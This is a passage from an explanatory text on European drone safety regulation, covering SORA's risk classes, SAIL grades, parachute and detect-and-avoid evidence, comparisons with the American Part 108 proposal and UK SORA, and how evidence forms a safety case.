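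The applicant must deploy the parachute at least 30 times without a failure to show that it works at least 90 per cent of the time. At least one deployment must normally be in flight, but the others can be on the ground if they exercise the whole chain from trigger to open parachute. As in failure-free software testing, the reasoning is that a device that worked 90 per cent of the time would have only a 4 per cent chance of passing. If a test fails, the applicant must find the cause before repeating it and change the design if necessary.

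A device that only just met both targets would not reduce the risk by 90 per cent overall. It would fail to open in 10 per cent of crashes, and in the other 90 per cent it would leave a tenth of the risk:

*0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.*

The overall reduction would be 81 per cent. EASA accepts an approximate result at medium level, and a device that passes 30 tests in a row probably works more than 90 per cent of the time. At the high level, a parachute must open in at least 99 crashes out of 100 to cut the overall risk by 99 per cent, and showing that by testing alone would take about 300 deployments without a failure.

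The tests also provide little evidence about whether the parachute will work in a real emergency, when something else has already gone wrong. The applicant therefore lists every probable malfunction that could bring the drone down and explains how the parachute would still deploy. If the main battery powers both the rotors and the parachute release, a dead battery would cause the crash and also stop the parachute from deploying. A separate battery for the release would solve this.

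The applicant has to show that faults in a mitigation do not make the operation less safe. For example, a parachute that opens by accident can turn a safe flight into an uncontrolled descent onto a road.

At medium robustness, a drone does not need the design evidence if it weighs no more than 900 grams and cannot exceed 19 metres per second. At that weight and speed, its kinetic energy is about 162 joules, below the 175-joule limit.

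### Avoiding other aircraft

A *detect-and-avoid* system keeps a drone away from crewed aircraft when the remote pilot cannot see the surrounding sky. SORA divides the task into five functions, and the operator has to show that each works:

| Function | What the operator must show |
|---|---|
| Detect | The pilot can find out that another aircraft is nearby |
| Decide | The procedures and training enable the pilot to choose how to keep clear |
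| Command | The data link carries the instruction quickly enough |
| Execute | The drone can climb, descend or turn well enough to carry it out |
| Feedback loop | The pilot can tell whether the manoeuvre is working |

The functions share the time available. Suppose a system detects a helicopter 3 kilometres away and the gap is closing at 75 metres per second, which gives the drone 40 seconds. If the system takes 5 seconds to confirm the track, the pilot takes 10 to decide, the link takes 1 to carry the command and the drone takes 20 to descend, 4 seconds remain. An extra 5 seconds of delay on the link would exceed that margin. A sensor with a longer range could make up for a slow link, but not for a failed one.

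One way to measure the whole system is the *risk ratio*. This is the chance that an encounter leads to a potential collision with the system working, divided by the chance without it, so a lower ratio is better. If the system cuts that chance from 1 in 10 to 1 in 50, the risk ratio is 0.2.

The level the system must reach depends on the *air risk class*, which reflects how often the drone is likely to meet crewed aircraft after the operator has chosen the time and place of the flight:

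| Air risk class | Chance of meeting crewed aircraft | Required level | What EASA expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Extremely low | None | No detect-and-avoid system |
| b | Low but not negligible | Low | Equipment that helps the pilot detect traffic, possibly built to lesser standards |
| c | Moderate | Medium | Systems already used in aviation, or others built to a corresponding level of robustness |
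| d | High | High | Compliance with the rules for that airspace without making it less safe or reducing its capacity; for more routine flights, recognised detect-and-avoid standards |

At the low level, the manoeuvre can be simple. Below 500 feet, EASA expects most drones to avoid traffic by descending rapidly to a height where crewed aircraft do not normally fly. At the medium level, the manoeuvre may need to be more advanced.

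None of this applies if the pilot keeps the drone in sight or uses observers to watch for aircraft. SORA accepts this in every air risk class if the operator has a documented plan for spotting and avoiding traffic. It assumes that an observer cannot see aircraft beyond about 3.7 kilometres. The observer's warning should reach the pilot in less than 15 seconds. At the closing speed in the example, the helicopter would cover 3.7 kilometres in 49 seconds, so a 15-second delay would use up nearly a third of that time.

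The performance levels that apply to a machine therefore do not apply to a human lookout doing the same job, much as an airliner's fault tree assigns no failure rate to the pilot. In its 2023 presentation, EASA treated an acceptable detect-and-avoid system as a future development. It also acknowledged that EU countries needed to apply the air risk steps more consistently. SORA 2.5 had left the detect-and-avoid annex unchanged because its drafters lacked time.

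### Evidence from test flights

Designers who build drones without following recognised standards can use the *functional test-based* route, in which they fly the drone for a set number of hours without losing control of it.

| SAIL | Permitted rate of loss of control | Minimum flight hours without a loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 in 10 hours | 30 |
| II | 1 in 100 hours | 300 |
| III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |

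The required test hours come from the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, which is three divided by the number of hours flown without a failure. Ten drones flying eight hours a day would complete 3,000 hours in 38 days. SAIL IV would need 30,000 hours, which would take the same fleet just over a year, and EASA does not consider the method feasible at SAIL IV or above.

The test flights must cover everything the operator intends to do, including the limits of speed, range and weather conditions. The test crew must follow the same procedures and have the same training as the operator's crew. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) adds that the designer should allow for customers whose pilots have little experience. Otherwise, a clean record could reflect the skill of expert test pilots more than the drone's design.

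The designer must also freeze the drone's configuration before testing starts, since a later change may invalidate the hours already flown. EASA warns that changes after approval may also need more justification than they would if the designer had used conventional analysis.

The test is hard to pass, even for a drone that is safer than required. A drone that loses control on average once in 500 hours, twice the rate permitted for SAIL III, has only a 0.25 per cent chance of completing 3,000 hours without losing control. A drone that loses control on average once in 3,000 hours, a third of the permitted rate, still has only a 37 per cent chance of passing.

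After a failure, the designer investigates the cause and may change the drone or its procedures. If additional tests show that the earlier hours are still valid, EASA allows the designer to continue the campaign from where it stopped. This is practical, but the 95 per cent figure then depends on the engineers having fixed the fault without introducing a new one. If one loss of control counted against the drone, the campaign would need about 4,700 hours to support the same claim.

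A successful campaign supports only some of EASA's design requirements for light drones. It covers part of the requirement on system safety, but the designer still needs other evidence that the development process found and corrected errors. It does not cover M2 devices at all. This exclusion makes sense because a parachute meant for emergencies may never open if 3,000 hours pass without a loss of control.

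Operators can also use flight hours as evidence. In one of EASA's examples, an operator has a SAIL II authorisation to fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours with no loss of control, the authority could allow SAIL III flights over areas with up to 5,000, if everything else about the operation stays the same. The operator must show that the busier area brings no new hazards, or that it has dealt with them. Several operators may pool their hours if their drones, procedures and training are equivalent.

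### Weaknesses of the method

The lower-level rule ignores how far the better dimension exceeds the worse one. To see when this matters, suppose a device reduces risk by a fraction *g* if the claim about it is true and does nothing if the claim is false. If the claim has a probability *q* of being true, the share of the original risk that remains is

*1 − q × g.*

A parachute with medium integrity (*g* = 0.9) and evidence that makes the claim 99 per cent likely to be true would leave 10.9 per cent of the risk. One with high integrity (*g* = 0.99), supported only by a declaration, would leave 6 per cent if such declarations were true 95 per cent of the time. The second parachute would be better, but the matrix gives it the lower grade. If declarations were true less than 90 per cent of the time, the matrix would rank the two correctly. SORA attaches no such probabilities to its assurance levels,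 so nobody can tell from the grades alone which parachute would leave less risk.

The same formula also gives the best argument for the rule. If a claim is only 80 per cent likely to be true, a perfect device still leaves 20 per cent of the risk and one with medium integrity leaves 28 per cent, so improving the device makes little difference until the evidence improves. Better evidence also has limited value for a device with medium integrity, because complete certainty about a 90 per cent reduction still leaves 10 per cent of the risk. Taking the lower level is a crude way to reflect both limits without requiring authorities to estimate *q*.

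A more serious problem is that the matrix grades each mitigation separately. Suppose a pilot uses the same data link to steer away from traffic and to release a parachute, and each mitigation fails one time in 10. If the failures were independent, both mitigations would fail together one time in 100. If a lost link caused half of each mitigation's failures, they would fail together at least one time in 20.

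SORA deals with some shared causes directly. No single failure may both cause a loss of control and make an M2 device less effective. The rules also prevent some double counting. An operator that claims medium credit because people are indoors at night cannot also claim credit for restricting when and where the drone flies. From SAIL III upward, the designer must assess the hazards of the drone's systems, which should reveal a dependence like the one on the data link. SORA does not normally require that assessment at SAIL I or II, so the operator or the authority would have to notice such a dependence.

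A declaration may also be mistaken. An operator that has flown only on calm days might believe that its parachute works in any wind, and an authority that reads only the declaration will not discover the error. Verification reduces this risk but does not remove it. For example, the FAA certified the 737 MAX even though the aircraft's safety assessment contained a mistaken assumption about pilots.

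EASA accepts weaker proof for low-risk flights because checking every claim would leave less time and money for checking the flights that could do the most harm. In the earlier example, a crash over farmland was 5,000 times less likely to hit someone than one over the town, so a false claim about the drone's reliability would do far less damage there. As the SAIL rises, SORA requires higher robustness for most objectives, and from SAIL IV EASA itself checks the design.

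Authorities can also check after approval. SORA's glossary describes assurance as the amount of verification needed before approval, and allows the rest to take place in later audits. Operators must keep their application documents for at least two years after the authorisation expires and their maintenance records for at least three years. An inspector can discover that a declaration has no test reports behind it by asking to see them. By then, however, the drone may have been flying for months, and inspections deter careless declarations only if they are frequent enough for operators to expect them.

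## How the risk of a drone flight sets the evidence required

What a drone operator has to prove depends mainly on the operation's SAIL, a grade from I to VI under SORA. The SAIL combines the danger to people on the ground with the chance of meeting crewed aircraft.

In step 1 of SORA, the operator describes the flight. Steps 2 and 3 determine a ground risk class, steps 4 to 6 assess air risk, and step 7 combines the two into a SAIL. Step 8 sets requirements for keeping the drone out of neighbouring areas, step 9 lists the safety objectives, and in step 10 the operator assembles the evidence. An error of one risk class can change who must check the drone's design, so EASA advises operators to have the authority confirm the first nine steps before they go further.

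### The safety targets and the model behind them

SORA aims to keep the risk to people outside the operation no higher than the risk they face from crewed aviation. It has three numerical targets:

| Risk | Target |
|---|---|
| Deaths on the ground | Fewer than 1 per million flight hours |
| Mid-air collisions where pilots mostly keep clear of each other by looking out, mainly in uncontrolled airspace | Fewer than 1 per 10 million flight hours |
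| Mid-air collisions where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart, mainly in controlled airspace | Fewer than 1 per billion flight hours |

The air targets cover collisions between a drone and a crewed aircraft. JARUS has left collisions between two drones for a later version, and damage to critical infrastructure needs a separate assessment.

Annex F of SORA contains the model for the ground target. In outline, it is the same calculation that compared a flight over farmland with one over a town:

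*deaths per flight hour = losses of control per flight hour × people per square metre × critical area in square metres.*

A *loss of control* is any situation whose outcome depends largely on luck or that the crew's contingency procedures cannot handle. It includes a crash, an escape from the planned area and an unplanned emergency termination of the flight, even if nobody is hurt.

The model bases the critical area on a fixed-wing aircraft's descent, which sweeps more ground than other kinds of crash. According to EASA, this may make the assessment more cautious than necessary for other drones, such as a multirotor that falls almost straight down.

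Because the target is fixed, the model also gives the highest acceptable rate of losing control. The drone may lose control at most once in a million hours if each loss would kill an average of one person, or once in a thousand hours if there would be an average of one death per thousand losses.

### The ground risk class

The operator starts with the *intrinsic* ground risk class, which ignores any mitigations. It depends on the drone's largest dimension, its maximum speed and the number of people below:

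| People per square km | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s | Up to 20 m and 120 m/s | Up to 40 m and 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, except people involved in the flight | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
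| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA | Outside SORA | Outside SORA |

The assumed critical area grows tenfold from each column to the next, from 6.5 square metres for the smallest drones to 65,000 for the largest. The population limit also grows tenfold from each row to the next. Each step up in class therefore means that a crash would kill roughly ten times as many people.

A drone must fit both the size and speed limits of its column, so a small but very fast drone belongs in a column further to the right. The speed used is the highest the drone can be commanded to fly, because a pilot who has lost control may not be able to keep it to a lower one. A drone of up to 250 grams that cannot exceed 25 metres per second is in class 1 at any population density, unless it flies over an assembly of people.

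The highest population density anywhere in the planned flight area or the safety margin around it determines the flight's risk class. A ten-kilometre route over fields that passes the edge of a suburb therefore gets the class for the suburb.

The operator may then lower the class with mitigations:

| Mitigation | Low robustness | Medium robustness | High robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people are under a roof the drone would not penetrate | −1 | −2 | Not available |
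| The operator chooses times and places with fewer people | No credit | −1 | −2 |
| The crew watches the ground and steers away from people | −1 | Not available | Not available |
| A device such as a parachute makes the impact less harmful | No credit | −1 | −2 |

Each point represents a risk reduction of about 90 per cent. For sheltering, EASA cites a review of time-use studies, which found that people generally spend at most 10 per cent of their time outdoors. This is an average, and EASA acknowledges that more people will be outside at some places and times. The sheltering credit could easily be too generous over a suburb on a warm Sunday afternoon, for example.

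If the final class is above 7, the operation is outside SORA, and the operator must change it or consider the certified category.

### The air risk class

The operator finds the initial air risk class, which ranges from a (the lowest) to d, by following a decision tree based on altitude, whether air traffic control manages the airspace, how near the airports are, and whether the land below is urban or rural. An authority can instead publish a map of the classes.

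Class a covers airspace that crewed aircraft normally do not use, such as a reserved area or the air close to obstacles. EASA also gives parts of northern Sweden as an example.

Operators can lower the initial class by restricting when and where they fly. Keeping the drone in sight, or posting observers who can see it and scan the sky, also lowers the class by one, though never to class a.

The air risk classes are qualitative. For ground risk, an operator can multiply a population density by an area and compare the result with the target, but no similar calculation links class b or c to a number of collisions per hour. EASA warns that local events can invalidate the assumptions behind a class, and an authority may raise the class. For example, a rural valley that is in class b for most of the year could fill with light aircraft on the weekend of an air show.

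### From the two classes to a SAIL

| Air risk class | Final ground class 1 or 2 | Final ground class 3 | Final ground class 4 | Final ground class 5 | Final ground class 6 | Final ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The more demanding of the air and ground risks determines the SAIL. Each air risk class sets a minimum SAIL (I, II, IV or VI), and the ground risk can only raise it. In air risk class c, where the minimum is IV, an operator that reduces the ground risk class from 5 to 2 stays at SAIL IV.

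A common reading of the scale is that SAIL *n* allows about 10<sup>−*n*</sup> losses of control per flight hour. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a technical paper on drones that fly away, uses exactly this formula. The ground model explains why the scale works:

| SAIL | Losses of control allowed | Deaths per loss of control at which that rate just meets the target |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 in 10 hours | 1 in 100,000 |
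| II | 1 in 100 hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100 |
| V | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 10 |
| VI | 1 in a million hours | 1 |

EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) to Proposed MoC Light-UAS 2510-01 SAIL V and VI* replies to comments on a 2024 proposal. In it, EASA attributes the rates for SAIL V and VI to Annex F. At SAIL VI, EASA expects every loss of control to kill at least one person on the ground.

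EASA's text of SORA describes the SAIL as "not quantitative". It says a SAIL corresponds to a level of robustness for each safety objective, activities that might help an operator meet those objectives, and evidence that they have been met. But elsewhere it says the SAIL maps a maximum rate of losing control to a set of controls, and gives the rate for SAIL IV as 1 in 10,000 hours.

The two descriptions are compatible if the rates explain how demanding each SAIL should be and the objectives define what the operator has to do. An operator at SAIL IV then does not have to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 hours, but meeting the objectives does not prove that the drone achieves it. Testing the rate directly would take about 30,000 flight hours without a loss of control, so for most designs it will remain an expectation for years. Design assurance levels for airliner software have the same weakness,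 since meeting them does not prove that the software achieves a particular failure rate.

### The 17 operational safety objectives

The SAIL sets the robustness that each operational safety objective (OSO) must reach. In the table, L, M and H stand for low, medium and high robustness. A dash means that the operator does not have to show compliance to the authority, although EASA encourages operators to consider the objective.

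| OSO | Subject | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Competent operator | – | L | M | H | H | H |
| 2 | Competent designer and manufacturer | – | – | L | M | H | H |
| 3 | Maintenance | L | L | M | M | H | H |
| 4 | Essential components meet an airworthiness design standard | – | – | – | M | H | H |
| 5 | System safety and reliability | – | – | L | M | H | H |
| 6 | Adequate command, control and communication links | – | L | L | M | H | H |
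| 7 | The drone matches its authorised configuration | L | L | M | M | H | H |
| 8 | Operating procedures | L | M | H | H | H | H |
| 9 | Crew training | L | L | M | M | H | H |
| 13 | Adequate external services | L | L | M | H | H | H |
| 16 | Coordination within the crew | L | L | M | M | H | H |
| 17 | Crew fit to operate | L | L | M | M | H | H |
| 18 | Automatic protection against commands beyond the drone's limits | – | – | L | M | H | H |
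| 19 | Safe recovery from human error | – | – | L | M | M | H |
| 20 | Controls and displays suited to the crew | – | L | L | M | M | H |
| 23 | Defined and measurable environmental limits | L | L | M | M | H | H |
| 24 | Design suited to adverse conditions | – | – | M | H | H | H |

The numbering of the 17 objectives has gaps because the previous version had 24, and JARUS merged or removed some of them. EASA describes the list as a solid starting point that reflects the experience of many experts, but it does not derive the objectives from the fatality target.

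An operator at SAIL I has to show compliance with only eight objectives, all at low robustness, while at SAIL VI all 17 apply at high robustness. The robustness required for operating procedures rises soonest, to medium at SAIL II and high at SAIL III. Most of the design objectives start at SAIL III or IV, so the lower levels rely much more on how people fly the drone than on its design.

OSO 7 applies at every SAIL and closely resembles ICAO's definition of airworthiness. The operator must check periodically that the drone is in a condition for safe operation and that its configuration matches the flight manual and the authorisation. So even a drone with no certificate must pass a version of the two-part test that applies to an airliner. At SAIL I the operator only declares that it has procedures for these checks, while at SAIL V the authority validates them.

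System safety, OSO 5, shows how the same objective grows with the SAIL:

- **SAIL I and II:** the operator normally has nothing to show. If a SAIL II drone has new or complex features with little operating history, the designer must explain in writing how the design minimises the hazards of a probable failure.
- **SAIL III:** the designer assesses the hazards of each function and reviews the design and installation. A simple written justification with diagrams can be enough for the review.
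- **SAIL IV:** the designer carries out a safety assessment to an accepted standard and has a strategy for detecting and managing dangerous failures.
- **SAIL V and VI:** the more severe a failure condition is, the rarer it must be. No single failure may be catastrophic, and software that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition needs development to an accepted standard.

### Who vouches for the design

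In Europe, the SAIL also determines who must confirm that the drone's design meets SORA's requirements.

| SAIL | Evidence for the design |
|---|---|
| I to III | The authority may accept the designer's statement of compliance |
| IV | EASA issues a design verification report |
| V and VI | EASA issues a type certificate |

The designer applies to EASA for a *design verification report*, and EASA checks the design against the SORA requirements for the intended operations. The national authority still assesses the operator's procedures, crew and organisation. A type certificate goes further by bringing the design under the same European certification regulation as crewed aircraft.

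The one exception to this scale is that an operator claiming high robustness for a parachute, or for the means of keeping the drone inside its area, needs an EASA report even at SAIL I. The report can cover only that feature, and the rest of the drone follows the route for its SAIL.

The steepest rise in evidence comes between SAIL IV and V. EASA calculates the failure targets for the higher grades in much the same way as British officials did for Concorde. It assumes that technical failures cause 10 per cent of losses of control, and that a drone has ten possible catastrophic failure conditions. For SAIL V, each condition may then have a probability of no more than

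*0.00001 × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.0000001 per flight hour, or one in 10 million.*

For SAIL VI, the limit is one in 100 million, ten times looser than the limit for an airliner.

Several commenters on the proposal considered these limits arbitrary or too strict compared with crewed aviation. EASA replied that rules for crewed aircraft mainly protect the people on board. In crewed aviation, deaths on the ground are about a hundred times rarer than fatal accidents, whereas under SORA at least one loss of control in ten at SAIL V is expected to kill someone on the ground.

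EASA concedes that it has no data to support assigning technical failures a particular share of losses of control. In a highly automated drone, they may well cause more than 10 per cent because the crew does less, so holding them to 10 per cent is cautious. But a complex drone may have more than ten catastrophic failure conditions, which would make the limit for each one too loose. EASA expects these two errors to offset each other and plans to review the numbers when it has accident data.

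### A flight over a suburb

Suppose an operator wants to inspect roofs in a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. The drone is 3 metres across, weighs 20 kg and can fly at up to 35 metres per second. The flight is in air risk class b.

The intrinsic ground risk class is 6. Most people in a suburb are indoors, and EASA generally expects a drone under 25 kg not to penetrate a building, so the operator can declare low-robustness sheltering. That brings the class down to 5. The parachute decides the rest:

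| | Parachute only declared | Medium-robustness parachute | High-robustness parachute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for the parachute | None | −1 | −2 |
| Final ground risk class | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| SAIL | IV | III | II |
| Losses of control allowed in the model | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 100 hours |
| Objectives at high robustness | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Objectives at medium robustness | 13 | 9 | 1 |
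| Objectives at low robustness | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Objectives with nothing to show | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Evidence for the drone's design | EASA design verification report | Designer's statement | Designer's statement |
| Evidence for the parachute's design | None needed, as it earns no credit | Designer's tests or other evidence | EASA report limited to the parachute |
| Evidence about the operator's organisation | An operator certificate, such as the one that lets operators approve their own flights | An audit by the authority before the first flight, possibly only of documents | Procedures and responsibilities in the operations manual |

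If the parachute meets the criteria for medium robustness, the operator no longer needs an EASA review, and a statement by the designer replaces the EASA report as evidence for the whole drone.

High robustness removes five more objectives and lowers most of the others, but EASA and the national authority must then verify the claims about the parachute. For one operator with one contract, high robustness may cost more than it saves. A manufacturer that sells the same drone and parachute to dozens of operators could spread the cost of EASA's review among them.

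The example also depends on several assumptions:

- **Air risk.** A suburb is a populated area, and the decision tree may put the flight in class c at first. The operator would have to bring it down to b, for instance by keeping the drone in sight. If it stayed in c, the SAIL would be IV with any of the three parachutes.
- **Weight.** Above 25 kg, the operator needs evidence that the drone would not break through a roof. Without the sheltering credit or a creditable parachute, the ground risk class would stay at 6. The flight would be at SAIL V, and the drone would need a type certificate.
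- **Landing area.** A parachute can drift, so the operator may need a wider safety margin. If that margin reaches a denser district, the intrinsic class rises and cancels part of the credit.

The operator could also reach SAIL III without a parachute. If the crew can watch most of the ground below and steer away from people, the class falls from 5 to 4. A drone no more than 1 metre across and no faster than 25 metres per second would start in class 5, and sheltering would bring it to 4.

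The model shows what the three outcomes have in common. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, a critical area of 65 square metres contains an average of 0.325 people. Sheltering cuts the expected deaths per loss of control to 0.0325. Multiplying by the parachute's effect and the permitted rate gives

- *SAIL IV: 0.0325 × 0.0001 = 3.25 deaths per million hours;*
- *SAIL III: 0.0325 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 3.25 deaths per million hours;*
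- *SAIL II: 0.0325 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 3.25 deaths per million hours.*

The calculated risk is the same each time because SORA lets a better parachute make up for a less reliable drone. This risk is about three times the target because the suburb is at the top of its population band and the classes are accurate only to about a factor of ten. It would meet the target at about 1,500 people per square kilometre. SORA's cautious assumptions about the critical area and the population density may make up the difference, but their effect varies from flight to flight.

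The calculated risk is equal at SAIL II, III and IV only if the parachute works. If it doesn't, the model still predicts one death in about 310,000 hours at SAIL IV, where the assessment never relied on the parachute, but one in 31,000 hours at SAIL III and one in 3,100 at SAIL II. The risk is highest at SAIL II because the drone may lose control every 100 hours and little else protects the people below. This is a good reason for EASA itself to examine a high-robustness parachute, even when the drone carrying it needs only a designer's statement.

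### Did the new version raise the requirements?

SORA 2.5 replaced broad descriptions of the area under the flight with population densities. Alejandro del Estal Herrero, Nathanel Apter and Stefan Hristozov, who all worked for drone companies, compared it with version 2.0 in *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models* (2025). They found that the intrinsic ground risk class tends to be higher in the new version, by as much as three points.

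One example is a multirotor less than 1 metre across, flying in its pilot's sight over a city with up to 50,000 people per square kilometre. With one point for sheltering, it moves from SAIL II under version 2.0 to SAIL IV under version 2.5, which in Europe means an EASA report instead of a designer's statement. Part of the increase is because credit for keeping the drone in sight was automatic in version 2.0, but the operator must now claim it as a mitigation. A similar drone weighing less than 250 grams would be at SAIL II.

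For drones of 3 to 40 metres flying out of the pilot's sight over populated areas, the new class is often the same as the old one or lower. EASA (2025) also expected the new version to reduce the evidence needed for many flights within the pilot's sight, and to leave national authorities less room to interpret the rules differently.

### The American proposal

The United States has mostly approved drone flights beyond the pilot's sight case by case. On 7 August 2025, the FAA proposed standing rules for these flights, known as Part 108. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists package delivery, infrastructure inspection and emergency support among the intended uses.

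Under the proposal, a manufacturer would declare that its drone meets standards the FAA has accepted and support the declaration with tests. The FAA would then accept the design as airworthy without issuing a type certificate. This process, called *airworthiness acceptance*, would be open to drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg).

The European system bases its requirements on the particular flight, so the same drone may need a designer's statement over farmland and a type certificate over a city. Under the American system, one accepted declaration would cover a drone model wherever the rules let it fly, and the FAA would deal with busier areas mainly through conditions on the operator. This would be simpler for a manufacturer with many customers, but the FAA would rely on the manufacturer's declaration for some flights that SORA would place at SAIL IV or above, where EASA examines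 the design itself.

The two systems also differ on which aircraft gives way. Under SORA, the drone is expected to avoid crewed aircraft. Part 108 would give the drone right of way unless the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position, is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, or is in the controlled airspace around busier airports. Drones would also have to give way over the most densely populated areas.

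The aviation news site AVweb reports in *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* that more than half of the comments on the proposal concerned these right-of-way rules. The FAA took further comments on the subject until 11 February 2026.

The final rule has been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July 2026. The FAA's legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The FAA could still change the approval process or the right-of-way rules in the final version.

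### The British version

The UK CAA's *UK Specific Operations Risk Assessment (UK SORA) methodology* (2024), a consultation draft, adapts SORA 2.5 to British law and airspace. It keeps the robustness matrix and the SAIL but replaces the air risk model. The British model uses a decision tree based on what kinds of encounter are likely, which airspace rules apply and whether the other traffic is known.

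The draft is also stricter about declarations. Applicants must submit evidence for every requirement that applies at their SAIL, although the CAA may accept a declaration for some. The CAA planned to check six objectives, including procedures, training and crew fitness, on every SAIL I application, and eight at SAIL II. From SAIL III, it would check every relevant objective.

The CAA described this as a higher level of checking at first, until it was satisfied that applicants understood the process. It argued that the extra work would be small because operators must produce the evidence anyway. By April 2025, the CAA was publishing cybersecurity guidance for operators under the SORA framework (UK CAA, 2025).

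In the British process, the CAA assesses the mitigations and decides the final SAIL before the applicant submits evidence for the safety objectives. The operator of the suburban flight would therefore know whether its parachute was sufficient for SAIL III before preparing the rest of the application.

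## How the evidence becomes a safety case

By step 10 of SORA, the operator who wants to inspect roofs in a suburb has parachute test reports, an operations manual, training records and a statement from the drone's designer. None of these documents shows on its own that the flight is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument from such evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

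A common definition, from a British defence standard, also describes the case as "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, omits those words from its definition because a safety case can be none of these.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the parachute opens in at least 90 per cent of crashes". *Evidence* is a body of known facts, such as a report of 30 deployments without a failure. The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the claim. In this example, a less reliable parachute would probably have failed at least once in 30 deployments.

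Most claims rest on other claims, so engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. They also record assumptions, which the case relies on without arguing for them.

In 2011, researchers at the universities of Virginia and York proposed separating two kinds of argument. The *main argument* is about the system, for example, that the parachute slows the drone, so fewer impacts kill. The *confidence argument* gives reasons to believe the main one, for example, that the test team used the same model of parachute, measured its descent speed accurately and reported every failure.

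SORA's two scales match this division fairly well. The integrity criteria supply the claims in the main argument, such as how much the parachute must reduce the risk. The assurance criteria supply the confidence argument by specifying what evidence the applicant needs and who must check it.

### An argument tree for the parachute

In the suburban example, a medium-robustness parachute lowered the ground risk class by one point. The top claim is therefore that the parachute cuts the risk of a crash killing someone on the ground by about 90 per cent. Five claims have to be true to support it:

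| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A crash under the open parachute is much less likely to kill | Measured descent speed, injury analysis, calculated critical area | Wind may make the drone hit people faster than it did in the tests |
| The parachute opens when the crew loses control of the drone | 30 deployments without a failure, analysis of probable malfunctions | In most tests, nothing else had gone wrong first |
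| A fault in the parachute does not endanger a normal flight | Analysis of accidental opening and other faults | The analyst may have missed a fault |
| The crew and maintenance staff do their part | Flight tests of the procedures, training records | A pilot may hesitate in a real emergency |
| The suburban flights stay within the tested conditions | Weight and wind limits, packing records, a population map that allows for drift | The operator may add a heavier camera or fly in stronger wind |

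The top claim is also open to doubt because these five may not be enough to support it. EASA's criteria also include hazards immediately after impact, such as fire. A designer who considered only the force of the landing could overlook the risk of a battery igniting on someone's roof.

Each claim can need its own tree. The 20 kg drone in the example stays below EASA's 175-joule limit only if its total speed at impact is less than about 4.2 metres per second. If it descended at 5 metres per second, it would hit with 250 joules even in still air. The designer might instead show that the parachute shrinks the critical area from 65 square metres to 13. A lethality of 50 per cent would then be low enough, because 0.5 × 13 ÷ 65 = 0.1. But the claim would depend on both an area calculation and an injury estimate, and either could be wrong.

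### SORA's safety portfolio

The operator submits its case as a *comprehensive safety portfolio*. EASA describes this as a structured argument supported by evidence, and lists what it should contain:

- a detailed description of the operation;
- every safety claim the operator made in working out the risk classes, with its robustness;
- the requirements that follow, including the safety objectives for the SAIL;
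- evidence that the operation meets each requirement at the necessary robustness;
- references that connect these documents.

A *compliance matrix* links each requirement to its evidence. For the parachute, one row might point to the designer's test report, another to the emergency procedure in the operations manual and a third to the training syllabus.

If the evidence is insufficient, the operator can gather more, change the design, add a mitigation or choose a less risky flight. If the doubts are about the parachute, for example, flying somewhere with fewer people may be cheaper.

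The matrix shows an inspector where the evidence is, but it need not include the reasons that evidence is sufficient. Most of those reasons are in SORA's criteria, but the operator has to supply more of them where EASA has deliberately used open terms such as "suitable" and "reasonably practicable". EASA warns against using SORA as a checklist, although its guidance describes the compliance matrix as one. An operator could fill in every row without considering what would make the parachute fail.

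### The argument inside a software standard

A manufacturer that follows DO-178C normally writes even less of the argument. It meets the standard's objectives, and the authority accepts that software developed this way is fit for its level. Holloway and Graydon set out to reconstruct the reasoning behind the standard. They kept to its wording where they could and avoided guessing at reasons it did not give.

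For level D, the lowest level with any objectives, they found that the main argument rests on two claims:

1. The software's high-level requirements properly develop the requirements that the system's designers allocated to software.
2. The finished program satisfies those high-level requirements.

Many of the other objectives, such as those for planning and change control, belong to the confidence argument.

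Both claims are about correctness. They support a conclusion about safety only if a separate safety process has already identified the hazards and produced the right requirements. Without that, software can be correct and still unsafe, as on the 737 MAX, where the MCAS software did what its requirements specified.

At level D, the developer supports the first claim by showing that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, are accurate and consistent, and can be traced to their source. In their reconstruction, Holloway and Graydon found no explanation of why this is enough when level C requires more. Members of the committee that revised the standard had broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why. Holloway and Graydon suggest that this disagreement may help explain why applicants report differences between assessors.

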